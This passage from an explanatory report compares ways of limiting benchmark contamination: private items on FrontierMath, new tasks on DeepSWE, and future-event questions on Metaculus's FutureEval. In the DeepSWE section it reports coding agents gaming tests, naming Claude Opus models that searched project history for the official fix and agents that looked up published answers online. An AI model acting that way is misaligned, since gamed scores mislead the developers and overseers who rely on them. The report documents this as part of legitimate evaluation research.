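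The 50 withheld solutions offered less protection than Epoch first suggested. In a reply quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Besiroglu described the set as an "unseen-by-OpenAI hold-out set", but OpenAI would see the questions. Epoch was also still finalizing the set in January, so it could not have used it to check o3's score when OpenAI announced the result in December.

Besiroglu also noted that OpenAI employees had publicly described the benchmark as "strongly held out". But OpenAI's verbal promise covered only training, so the company could still use scores on the problems to choose between versions of a model. Rival developers had no such access, so a fair comparison between o3 and their models depended on OpenAI's restraint, which outsiders couldn't check.

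### Newly written tasks

DeepSWE relies on new tasks instead of permanent secrecy. Experienced programmers compete to write the tasks for its maker, Datacurve, and many of them maintain or regularly contribute to the open-source projects involved. Shi (2026), an engineer at the company, reports in *DeepSWE* that the task descriptions average 2,158 characters, less than half as many as in SWE-bench Pro, and the reference solutions average 668 lines of code, about five times as many.

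The tests check what the finished program does, without requiring a particular internal structure. For instance, a task might ask for a function that can run both commands that finish immediately and commands that take time. The tests would run both kinds and check the results, but accept any names for the helper functions. This is meant to avoid the unstated requirements that made many SWE-bench Verified tasks unfair.

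With new tasks, an agent also can't find the official fix in a project's history. Shi reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 tried to recover the fix in 25% and 18% of the attempts examined, mainly on SWE-bench Pro, while the GPT models never did. These figures include cases where the model failed to find it. Agents with internet access have also looked up published answers during tests.

Datacurve checked whether its tasks were new by searching the original projects for similar changes. According to *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), it had found none as of June 5. It also reviewed the grading with human experts and a language model, and Shi says they found fewer mistakes than in SWE-bench Pro. But the published measure is how often the tests and the model disagreed, and either could have been wrong.

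Kim (2026), an outsider, reported a more basic problem in *Auditing DeepSWE*. Four of the 113 reference solutions failed their own tests, even when rerun separately. The tasks may have been broken, the tests may have been inconsistent between runs, or their software dependencies may have changed. Version 1.1 fixed some of the inconsistent tests and dependency problems. It also deleted later project history and moved grading to a separate environment, where an agent can't interfere with it. Most scores changed by only a few points, though Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%.

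Kim published this audit within five days of DeepSWE's release and spent less than a dollar on computing. FrontierMath's errors were much more common, but it took about a year and a half for their full extent to become known. Checking research mathematics is far harder than checking whether a program passes its tests, but secrecy also meant that few people could try.

Datacurve published DeepSWE's tests and reference solutions, which made Kim's audit possible. But this also limits how long DeepSWE can serve as a test of unseen tasks, because any model trained after May 26, 2026 may have seen the published material. The best score in June was 70%, for Claude Fable 5. By October, LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* listed a score of 79% for Meta's Muse Wonder, as reported by Meta. Muse Wonder may simply be better at programming, but the score alone can't rule out that it recalled published solutions.

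DeepSWE is therefore least likely to be contaminated for models whose training data predates its release, which remains true of the leading developers' models for only months. After that, researchers need altered tasks, such as MaxxBench's, to check the scores. Datacurve also sells training data for coding, so a customer could train a model on tasks in the style of DeepSWE without receiving any of the benchmark's own. Replacing the 113 tasks with new ones from the same writers would not remove that advantage.

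### Questions about the future

A test can prevent models from memorizing the answers by asking about events that haven't happened yet. In FutureEval, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, AI systems give probabilities for future outcomes, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and the organizers score the forecasts once the outcome is known. Outside developers enter their own forecasting programs, called bots, and professional forecasters answer some of the same questions.

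The professionals make it possible to compare seasons, because if one season's questions are harder, they should be harder for people too. In the table, based on Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), a negative score means the team of professionals beat the team of leading bots.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
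| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result was close to a tie, but its p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3 points, so either side could really have been ahead by about 6. The bots had still clearly improved since spring 2025, when they trailed by 20. No bot could have seen the answers, so this is some of the best evidence that AI progress is not just better recall of test items.

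Four of the ten professional forecasters beat every one of the 274 bots, even though the bots had far more chances of a lucky top score because there were so many of them. Combining the bots helped only if the team was selective. A team of the ten best bots almost tied with the professionals, while a team of all 274 trailed them by 12 points.

Another test produced a similar result in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that such tests favour short-term questions and that models can rely on prediction-market prices. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells human forecasts, but its second objection identifies a real bias. A model that copies accurate market prices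 can score well with little forecasting ability of its own.

Forecasting questions test whether a system can find relevant evidence, weigh it and give sensible probabilities for near-term events with clear outcomes. They can't directly test whether a model can write a correct program, prove a theorem or explain its reasoning well. They are also poorly suited to testing predictions about the distant future or very rare events, because organizers would have to wait too long for enough outcomes. A bot's score depends on its search tools and instructions as well as its language model, so Metaculus also runs a separate ranking in which every model gets the same prompt (Metaculus, *FutureEval*, 2026).

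### What each design costs

Renewing a test means paying to retest older models as well as to write new items, because a fair comparison requires running every model on the new version. In June, Claude Fable 5 cost an average of $21.63 per DeepSWE task at its highest setting, so four runs through all 113 tasks would cost nearly $10,000. Organizers could reduce the cost by replacing only some of the items each time. They could also publish the retired items, which would let outsiders look for wrong answers without exposing the current test.

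| Design | Main cost | Fault that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Private items | Outsiders can't check the questions or answers | Funders may have access, and developers of closed models receive the questions during testing |
| Regular renewal | Writing new items and retesting old models | Practice on the same kind of task still raises scores, and difficulty may change |
| New tasks, later made public | Expert work for a short period of clean testing | Later models may have trained on the answers |
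| Future events | Months of waiting for results, plus $175,000 a year in prizes at Metaculus | The questions cover few abilities, and bots can copy market prices |
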